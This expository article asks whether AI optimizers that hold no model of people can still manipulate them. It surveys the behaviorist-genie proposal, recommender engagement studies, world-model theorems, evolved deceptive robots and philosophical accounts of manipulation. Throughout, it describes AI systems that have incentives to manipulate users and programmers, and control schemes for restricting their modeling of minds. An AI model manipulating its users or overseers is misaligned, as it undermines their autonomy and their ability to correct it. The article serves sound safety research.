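# Manipulation of humans by optimizers that hold no explicit model of them

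## The proposal to build AI that does not model people

AI safety researchers worry that a system may get its results by changing what people want, believe or feel instead of serving them as they are. One proposed safeguard is to build AI that does not model human minds. Its rationale is that a system without a detailed model of how people think cannot work out how to manipulate them. Evidence on whether this is true comes from mathematical results on incentives, computer simulations and studies of social media platforms.

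A simple case shows the difficulty. A program picks the news items on a website's front page. Each time a reader arrives, it shows an item, records whether the reader clicked, and adds the result to that item's total. Items with better totals appear more often. The program stores only these totals, with no reader profiles, analysis of the text, or theory of moods. Suppose that after a year the readers are angrier, because infuriating items drew more clicks and so filled more of the page. Did the program need any information about its readers to make them angrier?

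The website Upworthy tested headlines by showing different versions for the same story to randomly chosen visitors. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analyzed an archive of 22,743 such experiments. The archive records how many people saw each headline and how many clicked, which gives its click-through rate. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised that rate by 2.3 percent, and each positive word lowered it by about 1 percent. These are small shifts in an average rate of 1.39 percent, but they appeared at an outlet that marketed itself as a source of positive news. A rule that keeps whichever headline gets more clicks would therefore favor negative wording, even if nobody had asked for it.

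The anger is still an assumption. At Upworthy, words associated with anger had no statistically significant effect on clicks, and words associated with fear reduced them. Robertson and colleagues make no claim about how readers felt. Human editors also wrote the headlines, commonly proposing 25 for a story, so the headlines reflected a good deal of knowledge about readers before anyone counted clicks.

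### The behaviorist genie

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, set out the proposal on Arbital, an online reference work about AI alignment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes a "genie", an AI that carries out orders of limited scope, from a "sovereign", which acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* treats the genie as a form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities. If a genie is ordered to paint a car pink, its task ends once the car is pink, and further effort gains nothing. Its builders can therefore limit its power to what its tasks require, and it can ask its user questions as it works.

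Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* defines a behaviorist genie as an AI "averted from modeling minds in more detail than some whitelisted class of models". The genie may still use whitelisted, or approved, models of people. An approved model might include how fast a person walks, which is enough to keep a robot arm from hitting anyone, but leave out what that person believes. The name comes from a comparison with B. F. Skinner's behaviorism and with a time when psychologists lost standing by discussing what goes on inside a mind.

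An AI that does not model people could still be very good with material things. Yudkowsky gives the example of inventing and deploying nanotechnology, and he thinks such an AI might manage some "pivotal" achievements, large enough to change humanity's position with regard to advanced AI. The idea appeals to him because the AI would be restricted but still useful.

Yudkowsky sketches two designs. One is a cleanly built AI, possibly able to modify itself, that detects from the inside when a problem is about to require modeling minds and hands it to an approved class of models. An AI planning an evacuation, for instance, would have to notice when predicting movement through corridors meant predicting panic, and use a permitted crowd model. This design needs a reliable way to tell whenever the AI is modeling a human or anything that humans partly affect, such as electricity demand or road traffic.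 Yudkowsky allows that the programmers might be a special case, in which the AI could have a better model of some of their intentions, though not one good enough to manipulate them psychologically.

The alternative is an AI that never had the capability to model people well, which Arbital calls a "known-algorithm non-self-improving" AI. Engineers understand its algorithms, it does little or nothing to modify itself, and they have shaped its abilities so that it is poor at modeling humans. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes a scenario in which the AI's strength might come from running on a very large cluster of computers while people continuously monitor its processes and the problems it is working on. The monitors could then leave strategies for manipulating programmers off the whitelist. This would take a lot of vigilance. Yudkowsky imagines such an AI trying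 to open a new area of human modeling once per second, with a person having to check every instance.

An AI designed to be limited will not necessarily stay limited. Humans cannot rewire their own brains for arithmetic, but they built calculators, and an AI with a restricted mind might likewise build the capabilities it lacks outside itself.

A ban on modeling people is an example of what Yudkowsky calls an epistemic exclusion, a part of reality that an AI does not model, or models only crudely. According to Arbital's *Epistemic exclusion*, nobody had investigated how to make one that an AI would keep in place as it changed itself. The obvious problem is that facts are connected. If designers forbid an AI to model the inside of someone's basement but otherwise push it to predict everything as accurately as possible, it may well develop some internal structure that does the same job as a model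 of the basement without technically being one. A working exclusion might not have to be perfect, since designers could accept some leakage and some loss of accuracy elsewhere if the result was good enough for their purpose.

Yudkowsky lists five aims for the design that detects and reroutes. One is to keep the AI from manipulating its programmers. The others are to avoid "mindcrime" (creating and mistreating simulated beings that can suffer) when the AI models humans, to avoid mindcrime in the AI's other internal processes, to keep the AI from modeling distant superintelligences or alien civilizations, and to make self-improvement somewhat harder to reach.

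Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that if any of an AGI's goals involve steps that pass through its programmers or users, then by default it has a reason to "optimize" those people too. For example, a genie that takes instructions will forecast more success when the instructions are easier, which gives it a reason to influence what its users ask for. The ban is meant to prevent such manipulation by denying the AI a detailed model of minds, without which it should be unable to work out what to do or say to influence people. Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, share the worry that modeling people could enable manipulation.

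Arbital acknowledges that the restriction has serious drawbacks. It would rule out several obvious ways to find out what users value, and it would leave unsolved most of the problem of corrigibility, which is getting an AI to accept correction. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented on the page that it would be shocking if people gave up so much efficacy for safety. He also doubted that the restriction would make AI much safer. He argued that if an AI is controllable only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it, and the fault will probably show up some other way.

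Christiano and Yudkowsky had a related argument about genies in general. Christiano did not see how an AI could carry out instructions without being able to predict its user well. Yudkowsky thought it was plausibly a lot easier to get a cautious genie to make a burrito than to build one that also predicts what people would think of the long-term effect of AI burrito-making on society. They disagree about how much useful work an AI can do while knowing little about the people it works for, which affects whether anyone would build a behaviorist genie. Whether such a genie would manipulate its users is a separate question that depends on how systems learn from scores.

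### Learning from a score

A reward is a number that a learning system receives as a measure of how well it just did. For the news program, it could be 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. A policy is the rule by which a system picks its next action from what it has observed, such as "show the item with the highest click rate, and on a tie show the newest". Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a policy that collects a lot of reward. The system acts, observes the result, and adjusts its policy, as when a program starts by showing items at random and then shows more of the ones that get clicks.

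The news program is close to the simplest version, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes under its usual name, the multi-armed bandit. The name compares the learner to a gambler trying out slot machines that pay at different, unknown rates. When each try either succeeds or fails, the learner can get by with two counts per option. If it starts with no opinion about an item, and readers then click c times in n showings, its estimate of the click rate is

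(c + 1) / (n + 2).

The program estimates a click rate of 6 percent for an item with 5 clicks in 98 showings, and 3 percent for one with 2 clicks in 98. It shows the first item more often but still tries the second occasionally, in case the early numbers were misleading. The arithmetic would be the same if the program were choosing between slot machines.

Bandit methods do, however, assume that what the program has already shown people does not affect how readers arrive. In the standard definition, the learner's actions affect its rewards but not the state of the world, whereas real readers remember what they read. Researchers use the term auto-induced distributional shift for cases where a learner's outputs change the data it later receives, including the people who supply that data.

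More elaborate systems differ in whether they learn how their environment works. A model-based learner estimates what each action leads to and what reward follows, and uses those estimates to plan. A model-based news program might estimate that a reader who opens a crime story is likely to open another, and put together a sequence of stories accordingly. A model-free learner does not estimate how the world responds. It might instead keep a running figure, for each situation and action, of the total reward that tends to follow, and adjust it slightly after each result. If sports stories shown in the evening keep leading to long visits, the figure for "evening, sports" rises, but the program has no explanation of why. Model-free methods can need many more interactions to find a good policy, which is a drawback when interactions are hard to obtain, but a busy website has plenty of them.

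"Model" in these two terms means a model of the environment. A model-based program that controls a furnace need not represent any people. If the environment is a crowd of readers, an accurate model of it is at least partly a model of people, and a behaviorist genie could use that model only if it fell within the whitelist.

Systems also differ in how much later rewards count. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward according to how far off it is. The total that the learner tries to maximize is

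G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. Now suppose a calm article earns one click today and nothing later, while a disturbing one earns nothing today and brings the reader back for one click on each of the next two days. If each day is a step and γ is 0.9, the calm article is worth 1 and the disturbing one 0.9 + 0.81, or 1.71. If γ is 0, the calm article is still worth 1 and the disturbing one is worth nothing. A learner with γ at 0 is myopic: it optimizes only the immediate result of each action. In the opening case the infuriating items earn their clicks at once, so a myopic program would choose them as well.

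An A/B test compares versions of something by giving each to a random share of users and measuring the results. *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing* (2019) describes how Yahoo did this on its front page. Each headline got an equal share of the traffic for a set period, and then all later traffic went to the winner. A bandit method that gradually moved traffic toward the better headlines during the test got 3.69 percent more clicks in an evaluation using recorded clicks and simulated user responses. *Optimizing Content with A/B Headline Testing* reports that newsrooms may test as many as a dozen headlines for one article. A company can test whole ranking programs in the same way and keep the one with the best results. The test then acts as an outer loop, a slower process that selects among versions by their results, and it can favor a policy that no single version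 would have reached by itself.

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show each user, as a video site does when it suggests what to watch next. Many recommenders aim to increase engagement, such as clicks, shares and likes. Engagement is easy to record, but it can differ considerably from approval. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified emotionally charged content hostile to other groups, compared with a feed that showed the newest posts first. Angry replies also count as engagement. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* suggests that Democrats on X (formerly Twitter) may see so many posts at odds with their values because they reply to object, and the algorithm learns from those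 replies to show them more such posts. The data are consistent with this explanation, but it has not yet been tested causally.

### Incentive, capability and representation

Whether a ban on modeling minds would prevent manipulation depends on three things that are easy to run together.

A system has an incentive toward a behavior if that behavior would raise its score, whether or not the system ever finds it. If angrier readers click more, a program scored on clicks has an incentive to make its readers angrier. This is true whether the program is a click counter, a sophisticated planner, or a faulty program that always shows everyone the same recipe. Speech-recognition software scored on a fixed set of old recordings has no incentive to change the speakers, because the recordings are already made and nothing it did to the speakers would improve its score.

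Capability, meaning whether the system can find out how to manipulate people, depends on what actions are available, how many attempts it gets, and whether its score responds to manipulation. A program with ten mild gardening articles to choose from will probably never discover what enrages people. With a hundred thousand articles and millions of visits, it may find the infuriating ones by counting visitors' responses. A planner with a good theory of anger could find them in far fewer tries, perhaps on the first.

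A human model here means anything inside a system that represents people's beliefs, preferences or reactions and that the system uses to choose its outputs. The speech-recognition software may well have one, since predicting what a person will say next helps it recognize speech, even though it has no incentive to change anybody. The click counter is harder to classify. Its totals don't describe any reader's mood or opinions, but each total summarizes how readers reacted to an item, and the program uses it to choose what the next reader sees.

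The behaviorist genie is barred from representing minds in detail. Yudkowsky argues that this also makes it unable to manipulate people, because a system that cannot model minds in detail cannot work out how to manipulate them. Its incentive to manipulate can remain. The argument therefore depends on the inference from lacking a model to lacking the capability, and a program that finds its most infuriating articles by counting clicks casts doubt on that inference.

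## What it means for an optimizer to hold no model of people

The click-counting program keeps some information about how readers reacted, so whether it has a model of people depends on how "model" is defined, and there is no agreed definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply the term "world model" to things as different as learned simulators and video generators. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a map of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, and a subway map that gets only the connections right, and found no natural boundary between models and everything else.

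Anyone enforcing a ban on human models would need something more practical, such as a list of what an inspector might find inside a system. Four versions of a news program cover the range of possible findings.

### From no model to an explicit one

In the simplest version, an editor writes two fixed schedules for the front page. One puts calm stories in the morning and crime at night, and the other does the reverse. The site shows each schedule to half its visitors for a month and keeps the one with more clicks. The winning program contains only a list of times and story types, and it takes no input from readers. The only data about them is a pair of click totals, which the company could delete after choosing. A ban on modeling minds would not cover this program. A ban strict enough to count the two totals as a model of people would also forbid choosing anything by how people respond to it,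 including a recipe after a taste test.

The next version responds to individuals. It records whether a reader clicked on each of the last three stories, which gives eight possible histories. For each history it stores one value for calm stories and one for alarming stories, 16 numbers in total, and it shows whichever kind has the higher value. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) describes this model-free way of acting as looking up an answer. An inspector could read the whole table and might learn that alarming stories do better after three ignored ones. The table records behavior but contains nothing about what anyone believes. A whitelist that allows a model of how fast a person walks would probably allow this table too.

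Tables of this kind get harder to judge as they grow. A table that covers the last 20 clicks has just over a million histories, and some of them may in effect pick out readers who are lonely or anxious, though nothing in the table would label them as such.

A large recommender cannot fill in a separate value for every possible history, so engineers train it to compress what it records. It might learn an embedding, a short list of numbers, for each user and each article, and adjust the numbers until the two lists together predict clicks. A user with the numbers (0.9, −0.2) and an article with (0.5, 0.1) would get a score of

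0.9 × 0.5 + (−0.2) × 0.1 = 0.43.

Nobody decides what the first number stands for. It may track the user's politics, or how easily the user takes offense, if that helps to predict clicks. A neural network that reads a user's history can also develop internal features that track the user's state from moment to moment. Both are implicit models of the user. A learner may even act to gather information for such a model, as a simulated recommender did when it used its early recommendations to profile its user.

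Here the inspector finds a mass of unlabeled numbers. One way to interpret them is to train a probe, a small program trained to predict a chosen property from the network's internal activity. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes a well-known experiment on a network that had learned to predict legal moves in Othello. Researchers found that the network represented the state of the board internally, and when they altered that representation, its predictions changed to match. The inspector could look for a representation of a reader's mood in the same way, but would have to think of looking for it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) also points out that it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network or in the probe, since the probe is trained too. A ban would therefore catch some implicit models and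 miss others, which is the same problem as with Yudkowsky's forbidden basement.

In the last version the model is explicit. Engineers train a component to predict what a reader will believe or choose after seeing a story, and a planner tests sequences of stories on that component before picking one. A good enough component would have some theory of mind, which Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, describes as having states such as beliefs about others' beliefs. Ward notes that more of this ability could help AI systems cooperate with people, but also deceive and manipulate them. The inspector would find the component, the data it learned from and the points where the planner uses it. A ban would be easy to enforce on this version, but harder when the model formed during training without anyone designing it.

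### Manipulation by natural selection

Natural selection, like the two fixed schedules, holds no model. Organisms vary by chance, some variants leave more offspring, and the surviving organisms are the only record of the process. Yet natural selection has produced organisms that control the behavior of other species.

The fungus *Ophiocordyceps unilateralis* infects carpenter ants in tropical forests. An infected ant leaves its colony's trails, climbs a little way up a plant, bites into the underside of a leaf and dies with its jaws locked. The fungus then grows a stalk out of the ant's head and drops spores onto the ground, where they can infect other ants. The fungus has no nervous system, and researchers who imaged infected ants found fungal cells all around the muscles but not in the brain. Nothing in this process worked out how ants decide where to go. Fungi whose chemistry happened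 to send ants to places that suited the fungus better left more descendants, and over many generations the effect became precise.

A biologist could learn something about ants by studying the fungus's chemistry, just as someone could study the winning front-page schedule to learn when readers like to read about crime. In that sense, the chemistry could be called a kind of knowledge about ants. But this would be little help to an inspector, because the fungus has no separate part that represents ants and that somebody could remove without changing the rest of its behavior.

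Natural selection has no model of anyone, yet it produced animals, including humans, that model each other. So an outer optimization loop that has no model of people can still build systems that have one, and inspecting the loop would not reveal those systems' models.

Researchers can use robots to run the same kind of process under controlled conditions. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, put robots in an arena with a food source. Each robot could emit blue light and see other robots' light through a camera. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, review experiments of this type, in which a simple neural network controls each robot and random mutations alter the network from one generation to the next.

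Within a few generations the robots were good at finding food but still flashed at random. Robots that had found the food gathered around it, so their lights showed competitors where it was. Selection soon favored robots that hid this information. Discover's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* reports that after about 500 generations, around 60 percent of the robots never emitted light near food, while around 10 percent still did so most of the time. The robots had also evolved different reactions to blue light, which strongly attracted about a third of them and repelled another third.

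The robots never went completely dark. Mitri and colleagues traced this to weakening selection pressure. As fewer robots flash near food, blue light becomes a poorer guide to its location, so a robot reveals less by flashing. The population settled into a state in which the lights carried little information and individual robots behaved very differently from one another.

The robots in this experiment did not need to represent what their competitors knew. A network scored better if it kept its light off near food, regardless of what produced that behavior. Evolving the behavior did require a light that the network could control, competitors that reacted to the light, and hundreds of generations of trial and error. The competitors were as simple as the robots themselves, so the result is weak evidence about how easily a similar process could mislead people.

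### The good regulator theorem

On the other hand, perhaps anything that controls a complicated system well must contain a model of it. If so, an AI without a model of people couldn't steer them well enough to manipulate them, which would support Yudkowsky's reasoning about the behaviorist genie.

The usual source for the argument is the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby. They consider a regulator that responds to the state of some system, where the state and the response together determine an outcome Z. A good regulator keeps the outcome as constant as possible. They measure this by the entropy of the outcome,

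H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z and the sum runs over all outcomes. Entropy is 0 if the outcome never varies. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 bit if two outcomes are equally likely. Suppose a room starts out either cold or hot. A device that heats the cold room and cools the hot one, so that the temperature always ends at 20 degrees, has brought the entropy down to 0.

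The proof is by contradiction. If an optimal regulator sometimes responded to the same state in two ways that led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by shifting some probability toward the response whose outcome is already more common overall. But an optimal regulator's outcomes already have the lowest possible entropy, so all its responses to a given state must lead to the same outcome. Since one response per state is enough, the simplest optimal regulator assigns a single response to each state, such as "heat if cold, cool if hot". Conant and Ashby call this assignment a model of the system.

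This is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Conant and Ashby say that other regulators can do equally well without being models, although they consider these unnecessarily complex. The assignment can also be nearly trivial, since, as Richens and colleagues observe, it could give the same response to every state. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* adds that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so it never has to work anything out. A regulator that copied its input to its output could count as a model. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, concludes that the definition is too permissive for the theorem to be any evidence for internal models.

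Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a more careful version in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. If a regulator can keep things within an acceptable range, an observer can always interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that update consistently as it receives new input. But the beliefs may be trivial, as in their example of a doorstop, which qualifies as a good regulator because it holds a door open. An observer may credit the doorstop with a belief about the door, but that belief never changes, because the doorstop has only one state. The winning front-page schedule is much closer to the doorstop than to a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue.

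A theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd puts a limit on how much a regulator can do without looking. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* illustrates it with ear plugs, which dampen noise without registering it, and noise-cancelling headphones, which listen to the noise and produce its inverse. In symbols,

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; A).

ΔH is the reduction in entropy that a policy achieves, and ΔH_blind is the largest reduction possible for a blind policy, one whose actions do not depend on the state. I(X; A), the mutual information between the state X and the action A, is the number of bits the action reveals about the state. To beat the best blind policy by one bit, a policy must use at least one bit of information about what it is acting on.

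This carries over to the news program only by analogy, because clicks are not entropy. A fixed schedule is like an ear plug. It can push all readers in the same direction, but it cannot adjust to each of them. Adjusting requires information about the individual reader. A record of three recent clicks supplies some, but it is far from a theory of what the reader thinks.

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* gives conditions under which an optimal regulator must build a model. The regulator must receive information in at least two stages, so that it has to store some of what arrives early, and it must store as little as possible. The later information can set any of a wide range of tasks. Since the regulator cannot know in advance which facts will matter, it has to keep exactly what the early information implies about how likely each state of the system is. These conditions roughly describe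 an assistant who reads someone's correspondence today and might be given any errand tomorrow, but not a program whose only task is to get clicks.

### Why capable agents need world models

Richens and Everitt obtained a much stronger result about what an agent must know to keep performing well when its environment changes. They measure performance by regret, the amount by which an agent's expected score falls short of the best possible. The changes are interventions on the environment, such as a treatment that cures some of the patients on a ward. They prove that if an agent keeps its regret low across a large enough set of interventions, without retraining, then its decisions contain an approximate causal model of the environment. One can extract the model by varying the mixture of interventions and noting where the agent's best decision changes. The model is exact if the agent is optimal.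 For small regret, the error grows in proportion to the regret, and the model may miss weak causal connections.

The extracted model includes causes that the agent never observes, provided they affect the score. If mood affects clicks, a news program that met the theorem's conditions would have to encode how mood affects them. But the conditions are demanding, because the agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment. A recommender that needs new clicks to adapt whenever its readers change does not qualify. The 2024 theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not influence its score by changing the environment, so it does not cover a program that changes its readers. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removed that restriction.

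The result of Richens and colleagues concerns agents that can pursue many different goals. A goal might be to reach the kitchen and then switch on the dishwasher, and its depth n is the number of steps it contains. The agent has a failure rate δ if its chance of achieving any goal up to that depth is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. A world model, for their purposes, is a set of estimates of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They prove that one can recover an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with

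|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For an event that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 at depth 51 and about 0.03 at depth 501. An agent that handles longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model, even if the agent fails fairly often.

The method is to offer the agent a choice of bets. Suppose the states include a calm reader and an angry one, and the action is to show an infuriating story. An examiner asks the agent to show the story to a calm reader 100 times, returning the reader to calm after each attempt. The agent's first move commits it to achieving one of two results: at most r attempts end in anger, or more than r do. If the story angers a calm reader 30 percent of the time, a good agent bets on "more than r" while r is small and switches at around r = 30. The examiner can estimate the probability from the value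 of r at which the agent switches, without inspecting the agent's internals. An agent able to meet such goals therefore has a policy that contains information about how people react, even if nobody gave it a component for modeling them.

Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees them fully, that any state is reachable from any other, and that the probabilities stay fixed. The agent must also be deterministic. They tested a version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about failure rates. The method still recovered a fairly accurate model, and the average error shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

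*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, which matters here because no program can fully see readers' minds. It also extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. The paper shows that the agent can be somewhat less general, since handling goals that offer a choice between two sequences of steps is enough.

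Richens and colleagues acknowledge that proving the information is in the policy does not show that the agent uses it to plan. They also proved that a myopic agent, which only has to bring about results immediately after its first action, can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. Such an agent must select the best action but does not need to represent how well any action works. Similarly, a program that chooses news stories only to get the next click can favor infuriating ones without estimating how likely they are to anger a reader.

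Looking further ahead would not by itself require the program to have a model either. The theorem applies only to agents that can take on many goals, and a program built solely to maximize clicks over a year has only one, so the examiner has no bets to offer it. The program may still develop a model if that helps, as recommenders with embeddings do, but neither theorem proves that it must.

A behaviorist genie is different because its makers want it to carry out a wide range of tasks. If these include long and varied sequences of goals that depend on how people respond, it cannot be good at them without encoding those responses somewhere in its policy. Yudkowsky's genie could avoid this by being good only with material things. It might then be too incompetent with people to manipulate them in ways that require flexible, long-range plans. That incompetence would protect less against a single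 effective trick that the genie, or a process selecting among genies, found by trial and error.

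## Whether influence that nobody intends is manipulation

The story goes that B. F. Skinner's students agreed to pay attention to him only when he stepped toward the door, and soon he was lecturing from the hallway. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle 1996) counts this as manipulation. The students didn't need a theory of what Skinner believed or felt, but they did intend to move him. Suppose instead that a program had controlled the lights in the lecture hall and had found, by trial and error, that dimming them whenever Skinner moved away from the door raised its score. He would still have ended up in the hallway, although nobody had planned it.

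Whether the program manipulated Skinner or only influenced him matters for the behaviorist genie. If manipulation requires intent, an AI that cannot represent minds may, by definition, be unable to manipulate anyone, but it could still change its users' beliefs and desires.

### Four features of manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed existing definitions of manipulation and found that they draw on four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

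The click-counting news program has an incentive to influence people if angrier readers click more. Carroll and colleagues do not think an incentive is enough for manipulation, since a system may never act on it. An incentive is not strictly necessary either, because a system with random settings could, by an enormous coincidence, behave as manipulatively as possible, and a language model can learn manipulative behavior by imitating internet text that contains it.

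Intent is harder to define. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. They want to separate systematic patterns from accidents. For example, a program that selects news articles might start by picking them at random and show someone an infuriating one. That could be covert, harmful and good for the program's score, but it would be odd to call it manipulation when the program has not yet learned anything.

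One possible check, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from work on what makes a system an agent, is whether the system would change its behavior if its actions had different effects. If calm stories started to draw more clicks, a program that was still counting clicks would switch to them. A fixed schedule would stay the same, though a company that kept comparing schedules would replace it. The click counter therefore looks purposeful by this check, even though it never plans.

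Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behavior, beliefs or preferences. A system can easily be covert without modeling anyone. Most readers do not know how a website picks its stories, and if the system is complex, its engineers may not know either. It is less clear what people must be unaware of for a system to count as covert. They might know that a program chooses the stories but not how the company trained it, or they might not realize that there is a program. Asking people about their awareness is unreliable, because they tend to agree when a researcher suggests that something influenced them.

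The remaining feature, harm, also requires no model of the person. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Applying this to a news program requires deciding what "without it" means, which could be a chronological feed, a competitor's program, or no website. It also requires deciding which changes in a reader are for the worse, and people will disagree about political changes.

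Some researchers avoid the problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues object that software that chooses math exercises to change what students know would then count as manipulative, even though that change is the software's purpose.

A system with no model of humans can still have an incentive to influence people, do so covertly and harm them. The dispute is over intent, and philosophers disagree about how much intent manipulation requires even between humans.

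### How much intent manipulation requires

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the most demanding of the main accounts. It defines manipulation as influencing people's decisions intentionally and covertly by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An example would be a psychiatrist who shows advertisements to people who seem depressed, at the hours when they are likely to feel worst.

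Their argument is based on autonomy. People are influenced in all kinds of ways but mostly don't feel manipulated, because they can notice an influence and allow for it. They cannot do this with a hidden influence, so they may pursue ends they never chose, for reasons they would not accept as their own. Susser and colleagues think this is a harm even when the result is good. Someone who had fought a bad habit for years and found it gone overnight would be glad, but might also be confused and suspicious.

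Covertness is the weaker part of this account. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk describes a father who keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She sees exactly what he is doing but still cancels the trip. Klenk also imagines a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter's algorithm favors emotionally charged posts and knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her. She still feels more resentment toward the media and the left after browsing.

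Susser and colleagues reply that in cases like the father's, the manipulator has usually tried to hide the tactic and failed. This does not seem to fit the case of the Twitter user, where the influence worked. Klenk adds that a car salesman who plays on a customer's pride behaves the same way whether or not the customer sees through it.

The click counter would not be a manipulator on this account even if covertness were not required, because a manipulator must also exploit people's weaknesses intentionally. The company that runs the click counter might qualify if it knew which weaknesses the program was exploiting and kept it running for that reason.

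According to Carroll and colleagues' summary of the philosopher Marcia Baron's view, manipulators need not be aware of any intent to manipulate. They need only intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how they achieve it. This fits ordinary experience, since people who will do anything to get their way seldom describe what they do as manipulation, and it would be strange if their lack of self-knowledge excused them.

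But someone who is reckless about means may still use means that aren't manipulative. A robber who wants a wallet and doesn't care how he gets it may pull out a gun, which is coercion. A campaigner who is willing to lie to win a vote may find that an accurate leaflet works better. Whether someone is manipulating must therefore also depend on the influence itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises a similar problem for Baron's related idea that manipulativeness is the vice of trying too hard to influence others. Someone who keeps offering sound arguments after being asked to stop is trying too hard, but is not manipulating anybody.

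If recklessness means knowingly taking a risk, the operators of a click counter can be reckless even though the counter cannot. A company that keeps its program running for the clicks, despite having seen evidence that it makes readers angrier, is pursuing an aim and knowingly taking a risk about the means. On Baron's account, that could make the company a manipulator even if it would much prefer its readers to stay calm.

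On Klenk's own account, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, without regard to whether the method reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. Klenk first called this careless influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation* he explains that he replaced "carelessness" with "indifference" because "careless" suggested someone lazy rather than a clever schemer.

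By this test, a meditation app's reminders are manipulative if its designers chose them only to keep people using the app, but not if the designers would have dropped them if the reminders hadn't shown users a reason to meditate. The test is the same for hidden and open manipulation, however alert the victim is.

The weakness of Klenk's account is its breadth. It implies that a parent who gets a toddler into a coat by making a game of it is manipulating the child, and that many sellers are manipulating their customers. A candidate who dresses well for an interview is probably manipulating the employer too, since a good suit is little evidence of what someone is like to work with. Klenk accepts that much ordinary influence will count, and answers that manipulation is not always wrong. That is consistent, but it makes the word "manipulation" less useful as a warning.

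Klenk argues in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online* that the algorithms that choose social media posts manipulate users because they do not intend to reveal users' reasons. He also doubts that most AI systems could aim to reveal reasons, since they do not even understand cause and effect. This doubt is no longer convincing for language models, which can discuss people's reasons at length, but it is certainly justified for a click counter. On Klenk's account, a click counter that has aims therefore manipulates its readers every time it influences them, even when it shows them a useful article about tax deadlines, while one that has no aims never manipulates anyone.

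Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks cases of manipulation resemble one another without sharing an essential feature, and that people use the word when someone seems to be operating a person like a machine. Features that make this comparison apt include exploiting psychological weaknesses, a lack of transparency, unwanted effects on the person and an intention to influence in this mechanical way. The click counter can have all of these except the intention, which would put it between the clear cases and the clear non-cases.

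### Whether a click counter can intend anything

Researchers have tried to define intent in a way that could apply to a machine. Suppose the news program's table lists a click rate of 6 percent for an infuriating article and lower rates for all the others, so the program shows the infuriating one. The click and the reader's anger are two things it might intend.

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner define intention causally. In Carroll and colleagues' rough summary, an agent intends an action if it performs the action, could have done something else, and rates the action at least as good as any alternative according to its own model of the world and its own utility function, a measure of how good each outcome is. The program meets the first two conditions, because it showed the article and had others to choose from. It meets the third, and so intends to show the article, if its list of click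 rates counts as a model of the world. But nothing in the list refers to anger, so the program has not rated the action by its effect on anyone's mood.

Under Hal Ashton's most basic definition, inspired by criminal law, a system intends a result if it had alternative actions, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The click meets these conditions fairly easily, since the program records clicks and gains from them, and its 6 percent estimate is a forecast of a sort. The anger does not meet them, because the program cannot observe it and does not forecast it. Under this definition, an AI prevented from representing people's emotions usually could not intend to change them, even if it did so reliably.

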